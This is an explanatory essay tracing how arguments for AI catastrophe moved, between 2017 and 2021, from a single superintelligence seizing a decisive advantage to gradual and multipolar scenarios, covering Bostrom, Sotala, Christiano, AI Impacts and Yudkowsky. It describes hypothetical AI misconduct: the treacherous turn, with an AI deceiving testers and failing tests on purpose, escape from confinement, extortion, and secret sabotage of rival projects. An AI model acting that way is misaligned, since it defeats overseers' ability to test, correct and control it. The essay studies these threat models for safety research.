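# The shift from single-system takeover to gradual, multipolar AI catastrophe scenarios, 2017 to 2021

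## The single-system takeover argument before 2017

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, perhaps its extinction. In the best-known account around 2014, one AI system would pull far ahead of every competitor and take control of the world. Between 2017 and 2021, several researchers who shared the worry described catastrophes in which AI improves more gradually and many systems work side by side, without any one of them taking control. A scenario with one dominant AI-enabled power is called *unipolar*, and a scenario with several is called *multipolar*. Whether the later accounts gave up the central premise of the older one or kept it in another form depends on what that premise was.

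The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the single-system takeover argument its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described it as the main thesis on which Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the field. He thought most of the other arguments for AI safety grew out of it.

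The argument starts from the problem of *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard partly because developers train modern systems by rewarding results, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and the reward can fail to match what they want. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give an example in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. Developers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles, collecting points without end.

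A wrong goal can cause a catastrophe only if the system that has it also has power over the world. Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about how a single system could get that power.

### How one project gets ahead

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it is over in minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier but did not exclude a slow one. His reasoning rests on a schematic equation:

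rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom saw several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. The developers could buy more computers and run more copies of the system. A system that read with a ten-year-old's comprehension but at a machine's speed could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Design effort would also rise, at first because people invest more in a promising project. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system makes most of the improvements to itself, and each gain adds to the effort behind the next one.

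In one of his worked examples, Bostrom puts numbers on this. Let *I* be the system's capability and *c* the constant effort of the people improving it, and suppose recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. While people do all the work, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and Bostrom sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the system's own effort, which the model equates with *I*, has caught up with *c*, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes seven and a half months. Capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover and becomes infinite at 18 months, so physical limits would have stopped the process earlier. Bostrom offered the figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

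The same equations show what happens to a lead. Take a second project that follows the first at a distance of six months. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 26 percent more capable than the follower. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, the follower stands at just under four times the crossover level, and the ratio between them is about 260 to 1. The follower is still only six months behind. (The calculation flatters the leader, because it lets neither project copy from the other. Bostrom grants that imitation helps laggards, but he suspects that a follower who falls too far back can no longer make sense of what the leader is doing.)

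A six-month lead is within the historical range. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the second country trailed the first by between about one month and five years. If takeoff took a few days, even the shortest of those gaps would let the leader finish before anyone else started. If it took several decades, several projects would probably go through it together. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. Bostrom gives the example of a one-year takeoff with two projects six months apart. If the crossover comes after nine months, the leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

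At that point the leader has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA), a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead required depends on the state of the world. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction.

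### What the winner does with its lead

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have been in a position to dominate the world. It did not try, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who argued for launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom lists what holds human groups back in such a position. People rarely stake everything on a gamble, and they cannot foresee how an unprecedented act will turn out. Conspirators risk being overthrown by a smaller group among them, and conquest takes enormous resources. An AI might share none of these inhibitions. Its desire for resources could be unlimited, a unified agent has no fellow conspirators, and a large enough technological lead would reduce the resources needed for conquest.

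Bostrom thinks a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would probably use it to form a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton is not bad by definition, and it could be a democratic world government. But after it forms, the future depends almost entirely on its goals.

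Two further theses make the outlook grim. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most final goals give an agent the same intermediate reasons to survive, gather resources and remove threats. Humans are a possible threat to the pi calculator, and they live on resources it could use. Both theses also apply to weak systems, but people can resist a weak system or switch it off, so in this argument a bad goal leads to catastrophe only if the system first gains a decisive advantage.

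Bostrom argues that developers could not rely on testing a system before release, because of what he calls the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI that behaved well while weak starts to act against humans once it is strong enough. A system with harmful goals and a good understanding of its situation would see that bad behaviour during testing gets it shut down or altered. It would cooperate, perhaps fail some of the harder tests on purpose, and wait. Friendly and hostile systems would therefore both behave well in the laboratory. Bostrom also imagines a history that would make it easy to trust such results. For years, self-driving vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, the public concludes that smarter AI is safer, and the people who warned of disaster have been wrong every time.

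The treacherous turn can also happen without a long deception. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy does good work for years, because that is the only method it knows. Then it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Until then it has nothing to hide, so tests of its intentions would find nothing. Nobody can stop it if it already has a decisive advantage at that point; otherwise it has to hide the idea until it gains one.

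### Why the jump matters most

In this argument, the hidden goal is fatal only if the system can overpower the world once it stops hiding, and it can do that only if no one else is close to it in strength. Both conditions depend on the rapid rise in capability. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski traced three of the book's conclusions to the assumption of a *discontinuity*, a sudden jump well above the previous trend. These conclusions were that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn was likely.

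Without the jump, the argument weakens in all those places. Rivals stay within reach of the leader. Developers first meet misalignment in systems too weak to do great damage, and can work on it there. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter's *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time*, a summary of Adamczewski's essay, that if progress were gradual, people would presumably see less capable systems try to deceive them and fail before more skilled deceivers appeared.

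"Discontinuity" is a slightly stronger word than Bostrom's text requires. He writes mostly about speed, and in his one-year example capability accelerates without a sudden jump. The argument requires only a gap that opens faster than rivals can close it and faster than overseers can learn from their mistakes. A sudden jump is the simplest way to produce such a gap, and it makes the argument hard to resist. If takeoff lasts a year or two, the conclusion may still follow, but it depends on how long the leads are and how quickly ideas spread.

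### Ahead of rivals, or ahead of humanity

Shah's summary also draws, in a parenthesis, a distinction that the older argument did not need. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap in intelligence between the most intelligent agent and the next most intelligent, which is an *advantage over rivals*. Whether human values or AI values shape the future depends instead on an *advantage over humanity*, the gap between AI systems taken together and humans, whichever system leads.

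In Bostrom's main scenario, one system is far stronger than both its rivals and the people who built it, so the distinction between these two advantages hardly matters. But either advantage can exist without the other. Suppose that ten companies each run an equally strong AI system, and that together the ten systems design most new weapons, manage most of the world's money and write most of the software on which everything else depends. None of them could defeat the other nine, so none has a decisive strategic advantage. Together, however, they have an overwhelming advantage over humanity, because no government, army or company could resist all ten. Conversely, an AI system could be far stronger than every other AI system and still be unable to defeat a mid-sized police force.

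Bales and colleagues describe a related route to power under the name "supernumerosity". Software is easy to copy, so the population of capable AIs could grow quickly, and if these systems cooperated, their numbers alone might let them seize a great deal of power. But they might not cooperate, and people might play them off against each other. For many systems to push humanity aside, something has to make them act together, fail together, or compete in a way that leaves no room for human beings. A multipolar scenario therefore needs an explanation of how this would happen, which Bostrom's scenario doesn't need because a single system has no one to coordinate with.

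### Gradual and multipolar views already in circulation

The ideas of gradual progress and a world of many AIs both predate 2017. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, retells the exchange. Yudkowsky expected the progression to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries and no single moment of change. The researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist side and measured the speed of takeoff by how quickly world output doubles.

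Gradual change in this sense could still be fast. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another shift of the same size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed as much about how widely the growth would spread as about its pace.

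Bostrom himself gave a chapter to multipolar outcomes, in which no AI leads the others but humans may still be ruined. Much of the chapter builds on Hanson's economics. Machine workers become cheaper and better than people at nearly every job, and wages fall below what a person needs to live. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people have some protection because they own capital. Capital has long received about 30 percent of world income, and in this scenario its share would approach 100 percent, so human owners could become immensely rich if property rights hold. If more efficient machines found ways around those rights, people could lose what they own very quickly.

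Bostrom doubted that a world with several superintelligent powers would necessarily last. Two such powers might emerge only days apart, with neither able to dominate at first. But research would by then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, so a lead of a few days could be decisive at the next big breakthrough, and a singleton would form then.

In Alexander's "ascended economy", which he described on his blog in 2016, no single winner emerges, even late. He imagined automated companies producing for and trading with one another, as the economy drifted away from human control until it no longer served any human want. These companies have an advantage over humanity, but the scenario doesn't require any of them to have an advantage over the others.

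## Many routes to catastrophe and a lower threshold, 2016 to 2018

Critics of the single-system takeover argument often objected that catastrophe would require every one of a long series of steps to succeed. In April 2016 the researcher Kaj Sotala answered them in a series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. He argued that AI risk is *disjunctive*, meaning that several different chains of events could each produce the disaster, so people would have to block all of them to be safe.

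He developed the posts into a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which he summarized on his blog in 2018. It came out in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* in 2024. The chapter splits the case for AI risk into a capability claim, that AI could become able to do humanity serious harm, and a value claim, that it might act on values that conflict with human ones. It deals almost entirely with the capability claim.

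### From a decisive to a major advantage

Earlier writers had usually stated the capability claim in Bostrom's terms. For instance, the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew the argument as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes. In their tree, a catastrophe happens only if an AI takes off, gains a decisive strategic advantage, and acts unsafely.

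Sotala thought that requiring a DSA was too strict. An AI could launch an attack that killed most of humanity and destroyed the AI itself. That would be a catastrophe, even though the AI never dominated the world and so never had a DSA. Sotala therefore proposed a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage* (MSA), which is a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counted a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more.

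He thought it made some sense to plan for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because a safeguard that could stop a world-conquering AI would most likely stop a weaker one too. But if a DSA turned out to be very improbable, people might conclude that most work on AI safety was irrelevant. Some defences could also stop an AI from dominating the world but not from killing millions.

Sotala concluded that an AI is much more likely to gain a major strategic advantage (MSA) than a decisive one. This is partly true by definition, since an AI able to take over the world could also kill ten million people. The claim that an MSA is much more likely depends on how little it takes to do damage on that scale. American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity already, and the Soviet biological weapons programme could make 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox a year. Sotala attributed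 the absence of such a catastrophe to the values of the people in charge. With such weapons, some governments have had the equivalent of an MSA for decades, so the threshold alone does not distinguish AI from older dangers. An AI's goals, and when it would act on them, matter more than in Bostrom's scenario.

Ten million deaths is also far short of human extinction. Sotala connected the two through what he called global turbulence, in which institutions are strained and long-term planning becomes difficult. A second AI project could then go out of control and do worse damage, or even gain a DSA, even if people had shut down the first AI. He did not estimate how likely this was.

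### When an AI would turn against humans

Bostrom's treacherous turn comes late, because a hostile AI does best to cooperate until it is strong enough to win. An AI that can do great damage but might lose has a harder choice. Sotala borrowed a simple rule from the researcher Carl Shulman, under which a rational AI attacks if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation)

Here P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and EU is expected utility, a measure of how well each outcome would serve its goals. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and continued cooperation 60, the AI attacks only when P is above 60 percent. If it expects its developers to shut it down next week, cooperation may be worth only 5, and the AI would then attack at any chance above 5 percent, even though it has not become any stronger.

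A rival AI can lower the value of waiting in the same way. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagined two systems that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

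An AI might also turn on its developers only to gain enough freedom of action to protect itself from a takeover by a stronger AI. It would have to evade or resist its developers and survive, which could take far less power than taking over the world. An AI with an MSA could also extort resources by threatening limited damage. Sotala thought this more likely if the AI believed that nobody could trace it, had human allies, or ran an organization that nobody could attack without greatly harming bystanders. It might also expect to be too unimportant to punish if stronger AIs were already causing trouble.

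The threshold also depends on what the AI values and what it needs. A system built to maximize the happiness of people now alive would be reluctant to kill them, so it would need a subtler and more skilful way of taking control. A system that runs on electricity from human power stations must keep them working until it can build its own. Sotala (2016) wrote in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that the more selectively an AI can deprive its opponents of resources, the lower its threshold for attacking. Greater automation also lowers the threshold, because the AI then depends less on human workers.

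All of this assumes that the AI calculates well. Sotala listed irrationality among both the factors that make an attack more likely and those that make it less likely.

The one advantage of an early turn for humanity is that a weak attacker will often fail. This fits Rohin Shah's expectation that, under gradual progress, people would see clumsy deceivers before skilled ones. In Sotala's version, however, an attack that served as a warning could still kill millions of people.

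### How AI could become strong enough

Sotala began with *individual takeoff*, in which a single AI comes to dominate humanity. He described three processes that could cause it, alone or together:

- In a hardware overhang, computers are already more powerful than the available software can exploit. Once someone finds the right algorithm, thousands or millions of copies of an AI can run at once.
- In a speed explosion, an AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and designs the next generation sooner. The process is slower if people still have to do much of the manufacturing.
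- An intelligence explosion is the cycle of self-improvement in Bostrom's account.

An overhang could appear even if the first general AI needed a lot of hardware, because later software might need much less. Sotala's example was a 2015 program that learned to play Atari games on specialized graphics chips. A year later, a different method got better results on an ordinary processor with less training time. Sotala also considered the objection that the world is too unpredictable for any mind to plan how to conquer it. He replied that expert players of most games can't calculate a winning strategy from the first move either, but they beat novices by responding better as the game goes on.

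*Collective takeoff* starts from doubts about the single-AI scenario. Magnus Vinding and Robin Hanson had argued that much of what looks like individual intelligence depends on the tools and knowledge of a whole society. In 2008, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that because the rest of the economy improves while an AI improves itself, the AI does better to specialize and trade than to make everything on its own. But AIs that think faster than people can also exchange ideas faster, and would gain more by trading with one another than with humans. Hall imagined an AI economy that grew from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion within a decade, which at a steady rate means doubling about every seven months.

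Sotala concluded that a community of AIs could together gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over humanity, even if none of its members could gain one alone. No single system would need an advantage over its rivals.

Power could also pass to AI without any takeoff. Companies that automate their management have to give AI systems the authority to make decisions. As people upgrade these systems and give them more to do, the systems could come to control large parts of society. Sotala thought this could lead to a DSA or an MSA, depending on how much power people handed over.

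The last route requires only great skill in one dangerous field, which Sotala called a crucial capability. In his 2016 example, an AI is better at making biological weapons than the world is at defending against them, but has only moderate skills in logistics and production. It releases deadly plagues, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned human facilities. Attackers have an edge here because defenders have to stop every attack.

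The chapter adds cyberwarfare and social manipulation to the list of crucial capabilities. The evidence for cyberwarfare was weaker. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care, but Sotala acknowledged that no cyberattack was yet known to have directly caused deaths. How much skill an AI would need depends on the world's defences. A reader of *Some conceptual highlights* concluded from this that work against pandemics might also reduce the risk from AI by taking away one of the weapons an AI could use.

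### How AI could become free to act

Even a very capable AI can do little harm if it cannot affect the outside world, so developers might try to confine it. Sotala accepted that careful design might make this work, but he was less confident that everyone would want to keep an AI confined.

Competition is the most general reason to release an AI system. A company that lets AI make decisions quickly may beat one that waits for human approval. Even after Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 through a fault in its trading software, other firms still trusted algorithms with enormous sums. Armed forces have a similar incentive, and in some missile defence systems the operators already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

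People might also release an AI to commit crimes, or because they think confining it is wrong, or because they trust it too much. A person close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might release a dangerous AI for even a small chance that it would save them. The law would not necessarily prevent this. According to work that Sotala cited, someone in the United States could register a limited liability company, give an AI control of it in the operating agreement, and then withdraw.

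An AI could also gain control without leaving its confinement. Suppose its official role at a company is only to give advice, and its advice has never been wrong. No manager wants to risk their job by overruling it, so in practice the AI makes the decisions, even though every safeguard is still in place and nobody has chosen to release it.

### One AI or many

Sotala expected several AIs to exist at once. Only one would matter if the first gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) almost immediately, or if one group kept a long lead over everyone else. He thought such a lead was unlikely to last in such a competitive field, unless the leader had a secret breakthrough or computing power that others could not get. Successfully confining the first AI makes it more likely that there will be several, because other projects can catch up in the meantime.

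Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, argued against the hope that humans could play several AIs off against one another. He thought superintelligent agents would more probably do this to humans, or that humans would be caught in the crossfire. In the chapter he accepted that AIs with human values could help defend people against the others, but only if enough of them had such values. Developers also have to confine each additional AI successfully, and those who take time over safety may lose to those who do not.

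Sotala combined these possibilities into four example scenarios:

| Scenario | Advantage | Source of power | How AI becomes free to act | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | Gradual shift in power | Release for economic reasons | Many |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Many |
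| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | Crucial capabilities | Officially confined, but in control | One |

In the last of these, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI, whose code secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects until Google dominates the world. The desperate AIs are prototypes of modest ability. Each suspects that another is more capable, so it attacks despite poor odds of success. Together they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

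Sotala gave up much of Bostrom's premise. The desperate AIs have no lead over their rivals, and attack because they fear that they are behind. An AI with a major strategic advantage does not need general superiority or a sudden jump in ability, and it does not have to survive its own attack. Sotala kept the requirement that an AI, or a group of AIs, be able to overcome human defences in at least one area, and he kept the decisive strategic advantage as one possibility among several.

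He was less clear about groups of AIs. In the gradual takeover, AIs come to make all the decisions and people depend on them, but he classed their advantage as only major. In Hall's trading economy, he allowed that a community of AIs could have a decisive advantage. The difference may be how far the AIs act as a unit. Sotala had noted in 2016 that the line between many collaborating AIs and one AI with many parts is a matter of degree.

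### The arithmetic of "or"

The probability of a disaster depends heavily on whether it requires all of its conditions or just one of them. According to the EA Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster that requires every condition can be no more likely than the least likely condition, while a disaster for which any one condition is enough is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

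Suppose that there are five routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 5 percent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If they are fully correlated, so that either all of them occur or none does, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the same as for a single route.

Sotala's routes are not independent. Nearly all require an AI whose values conflict with human ones, so a reliable method of alignment would make most of them less likely at once. An AI also has to become capable and free to act. His argument therefore has several lists of alternatives joined by "and", which is how Barrett and Baum's tree began. The EA Forum entry describes real disasters as the product of a similar mixture, in which some conditions are required together and others are alternatives.

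Each route also requires several conditions to hold. A route with five independent conditions, each with a probability of 55 percent, has a probability of about 5 percent. If each condition instead has a probability of 40 percent, the route's probability falls to about 1 percent, and the chance that at least one of five such independent routes occurs is only about 5 percent. Moderately lower estimates for the individual conditions can therefore cancel the effect of having five routes.

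A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* made a similar objection in 2016, arguing that an AI's first escape attempt could fail because the program crashes or its database becomes inconsistent, as happens in any large software project. The commenter called the assumption that nothing like this would go wrong "highly conjunctive", and complained that Sotala had left out everything people might do to correct matters. Sotala replied by asking whether the commenter was assuming that there would be only one such AI, that nobody would ever release it, and that it could not gain control while confined. He thought the way to find human countermeasures was first to work out what would happen without any. That is a reasonable way to look for safeguards, but it does not give the probability of a catastrophe in a world where people use them.

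### Wei Dai's list

The computer engineer Wei Dai took the disjunctive view further. In a 2019 comment on Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like", he doubted that any single story could capture most of the risk. He suggested that AI-powered propaganda might leave everyone effectively insane. In another of his scenarios, a world of many AIs ends up dominated by one. AI-run companies merge because AIs can coordinate more easily than people. Some countries, seeking a competitive edge, allow the mergers until one AI controls a whole economy, gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity and turns against it. Dai still thought the older picture of a sudden takeover quite plausible, for example if there was a large hardware overhang.

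The same year, he published a list called "The Main Sources of AI Risk?". It began with 26 entries and had grown to 35 by August 2021, with the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as a second author. They include badly specified goals, extortion between AIs, the deliberate corruption of human values, and a gradual loss of influence by people who cannot compete. Dai hoped the list would be complete enough that avoiding every entry would remove most of the known existential risk from AI. He warned that some entries were causes or subcategories of others. The calculation for independent routes therefore does not apply to the list as it stands.

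In a 2020 exchange with Dai, Richard Ngo questioned how much weight such lists deserved. He pointed out that most of the arguments had not been critically examined in even one blog post. He suspected that the few well-developed arguments made the others look more credible than they were, and asked whether Dai's would still be convincing if Yudkowsky was wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano was wrong about AI systems that seek influence. Dai answered that he had written many of them for that case, in which AI does what its users intend. Those risks would remain even if someone solved the alignment problem, so they are less connected to the routes that Sotala described. Ngo still wanted much more detailed arguments before he would assign any of the risks a substantial probability.

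## The case for gradual takeoff and the dispute over it, 2018 to 2021

Sotala described several ways for AI to do catastrophic damage without a sudden jump in ability, but he did not say how likely a jump was. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, took up that question in February 2018 in his essay "Takeoff speeds". He thought AI would probably improve continuously, and that weaker systems would transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. The first project to reach superintelligence would then face rivals with systems almost as good as its own.

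Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although it lasts only a few years and Bostrom would have called it moderate. Christiano argued that in a slow takeoff AI would have larger effects sooner, because the systems that come before superintelligence would already matter a great deal.

### The output-doubling test

To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected output to double over an eight-year period before it first doubled over a two-year period.

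Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. When Christiano wrote, world output was growing by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. A slow takeoff therefore includes several years of growth at about six times the usual rate before growth reaches 100 percent. On the opposing view, as he described it, growth would go from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without an intermediate period of growth at around 30 percent.

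The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

A takeoff can pass this test and still be very quick. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling leads to a two-year one, then a one-year one, and so on. All the doublings after the four-year one would together take only four more years, and physical limits would have to stop the process before then. Christiano guessed that the gap between AI that raised growth to about 50 percent and AI that raised it to 100 percent would be years, rather than months or decades.

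### Why weaker systems should come first

The argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it earlier. The second is that a slightly worse version of a superintelligence would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. Few people would dispute the first, and most of the essay defends the second. Christiano thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

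Christiano considered human evolution the best argument for fast takeoff. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, but only humans have developed science and industry and gone to the Moon. If AI had to pass through a chimpanzee stage, it might be nearly useless one year and overwhelming soon afterwards. Christiano answered that evolution was not trying to produce animals that are good at science, and that progress can be smooth on the measure a process optimizes but very uneven on others. AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise steadily. He thought that an AI at the chimpanzee stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

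A reader raised a harder version of the problem, which was that John von Neumann was far better at making technology than an ordinary person, even though their brains were about the same size. Christiano replied that his answer still applied but was somewhat weaker, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

Others expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to depend on a missing ingredient, and AI to leap ahead when someone found it. Christiano replied that such discoveries are uncommon in the history of technology, and that earlier applications of AI had relied relatively little on key insights. He gave a similar answer to the argument that a small improvement might turn a weak AI into one with no obvious limit, by taking it past the threshold of universality,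 the ability to learn almost anything given enough time. He argued that if universality is so valuable, developers will accept higher costs and slower systems to get it early, so the first universal systems will be poor ones.

The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. The mediocre AI will speed up research, so progress will already be accelerating when the better AI arrives.

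Another argument for a fast takeoff is that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a project that finished training could immediately run a huge number of copies. Christiano replied that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it. He applied the same reasoning to weapons, arguing that a group that spent less and moved earlier would have gained a large military advantage and could have used it to seize the later project's work. In Bostrom's main scenario the leader pulls away from its rivals, whereas in Christiano's the potential gains are so large that investment keeps several projects close together.

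### What Christiano still expected

Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, and expected its early stages to spread across a large part of the economy. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

He wrote that someone 12 months ahead in AGI might still gain a DSA, but that such a lead would be about as hard to get as building aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else. The comparison makes sense if the whole world has sped up. Once output doubles in a year, 12 months contain as much growth as about 23 years do now, and in Bostrom's six historical cases the second country was never more than about five years behind. The comparison also assumes that rivals copy one another faster as research accelerates. If copying stays slow,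 a year's lead could be much easier to get.

The essay is therefore mainly about one system's advantage over its rivals. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems together still become far more capable than people within a few years. Eric Drexler's model from the same period, which described AI as a growing collection of services, also had many systems improving step by step.

Christiano thought that a slow takeoff would give people some warning and some time to experiment with safety methods. Policymakers would see what was happening, but they would have only a few years to respond, in a world already changing very quickly. One reader pointed out that having several superintelligences could make safety harder to achieve, because an AI with human values would have to compete with others already in use that did not share them. Christiano agreed that neither a slow nor a fast takeoff was strictly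 easier to survive.

### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts examined the same question in a 2018 review, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which goes through 11 arguments for expecting a discontinuity. The group considered the question important partly because a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) arguably requires a large discontinuity.

Christiano answered several of these arguments. Another is that software is easy to copy, so once one AGI exists, there could soon be millions. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A better audio player can spread to many machines at once, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

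Smooth technical progress might also cross a threshold where its value jumps, as when boats become just good enough to reach the next island. The review's counterexample is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers get for their money would not. AI Impacts offered this as a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supported it.

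The group was also not persuaded by the argument from self-improvement, because feedback loops are common and rarely become strong enough to dominate everything else. It said that a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its mind. It concluded that none of the arguments justified putting the probability of a large discontinuity above the very low base rate for all technologies, though it considered the question open.

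The base rate came from a separate historical study, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts last updated substantially in April 2020. It measures a jump by how many years it puts progress ahead of the earlier trend. For example, if performance had been rising by two units a year and reached 600 units five years ago, a new machine that reaches 800 adds 200 units. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

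AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found ten events that clearly broke from the past trend and brought more than a century of progress at once. These events affected 12 of the trends (32 percent). Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treated these figures as a rough upper limit. Even in these trends, only 1.4 percent of new data points were large, clear jumps. In AI, the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no jump of more than ten years of progress. Neither did the error rate in image recognition when the well-known neural network AlexNet won a competition in 2012.

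Some of the ten events had little practical importance. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Germany's Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles into the air but could not hit anything smaller than a city. By contrast, the first atomic bombs raised the power of explosives for their weight more than two-thousandfold, after a rise of only about fourfold over roughly a thousand years. It is less clear that they were a jump in destruction per dollar.

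The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, illustrates the argument about thresholds. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to cross. The first that could was about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. Grace noted that someone who followed the separate trends in plane and rocket speeds could have foreseen a similar jump with intercontinental missiles. The study supports Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, but it also shows that smooth progress on one measure can produce a jump on another that people care about.

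### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" almost line by line and then debated it with Christiano, and the whole exchange was published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had misdescribed the opposing view. Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year and then "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He did not expect growth of 3,000 percent at any point.

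He thought world output was one of the least likely measures to show that AI was coming, because an invention has to get past regulators and bureaucracies before it can affect the economy. He said that designing a vaccine already took only a day and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. He expected the economy to stay on trend until an AI was capable enough to ignore the rules. Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build more factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips.

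Yudkowsky mainly disputed the second premise of Christiano's argument. He argued that an earlier system may have 95 percent of the technology but less than 10 percent of the effect. He knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He used a nuclear reactor as an example of a threshold. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. He thought that self-improving AI could have a similar threshold.

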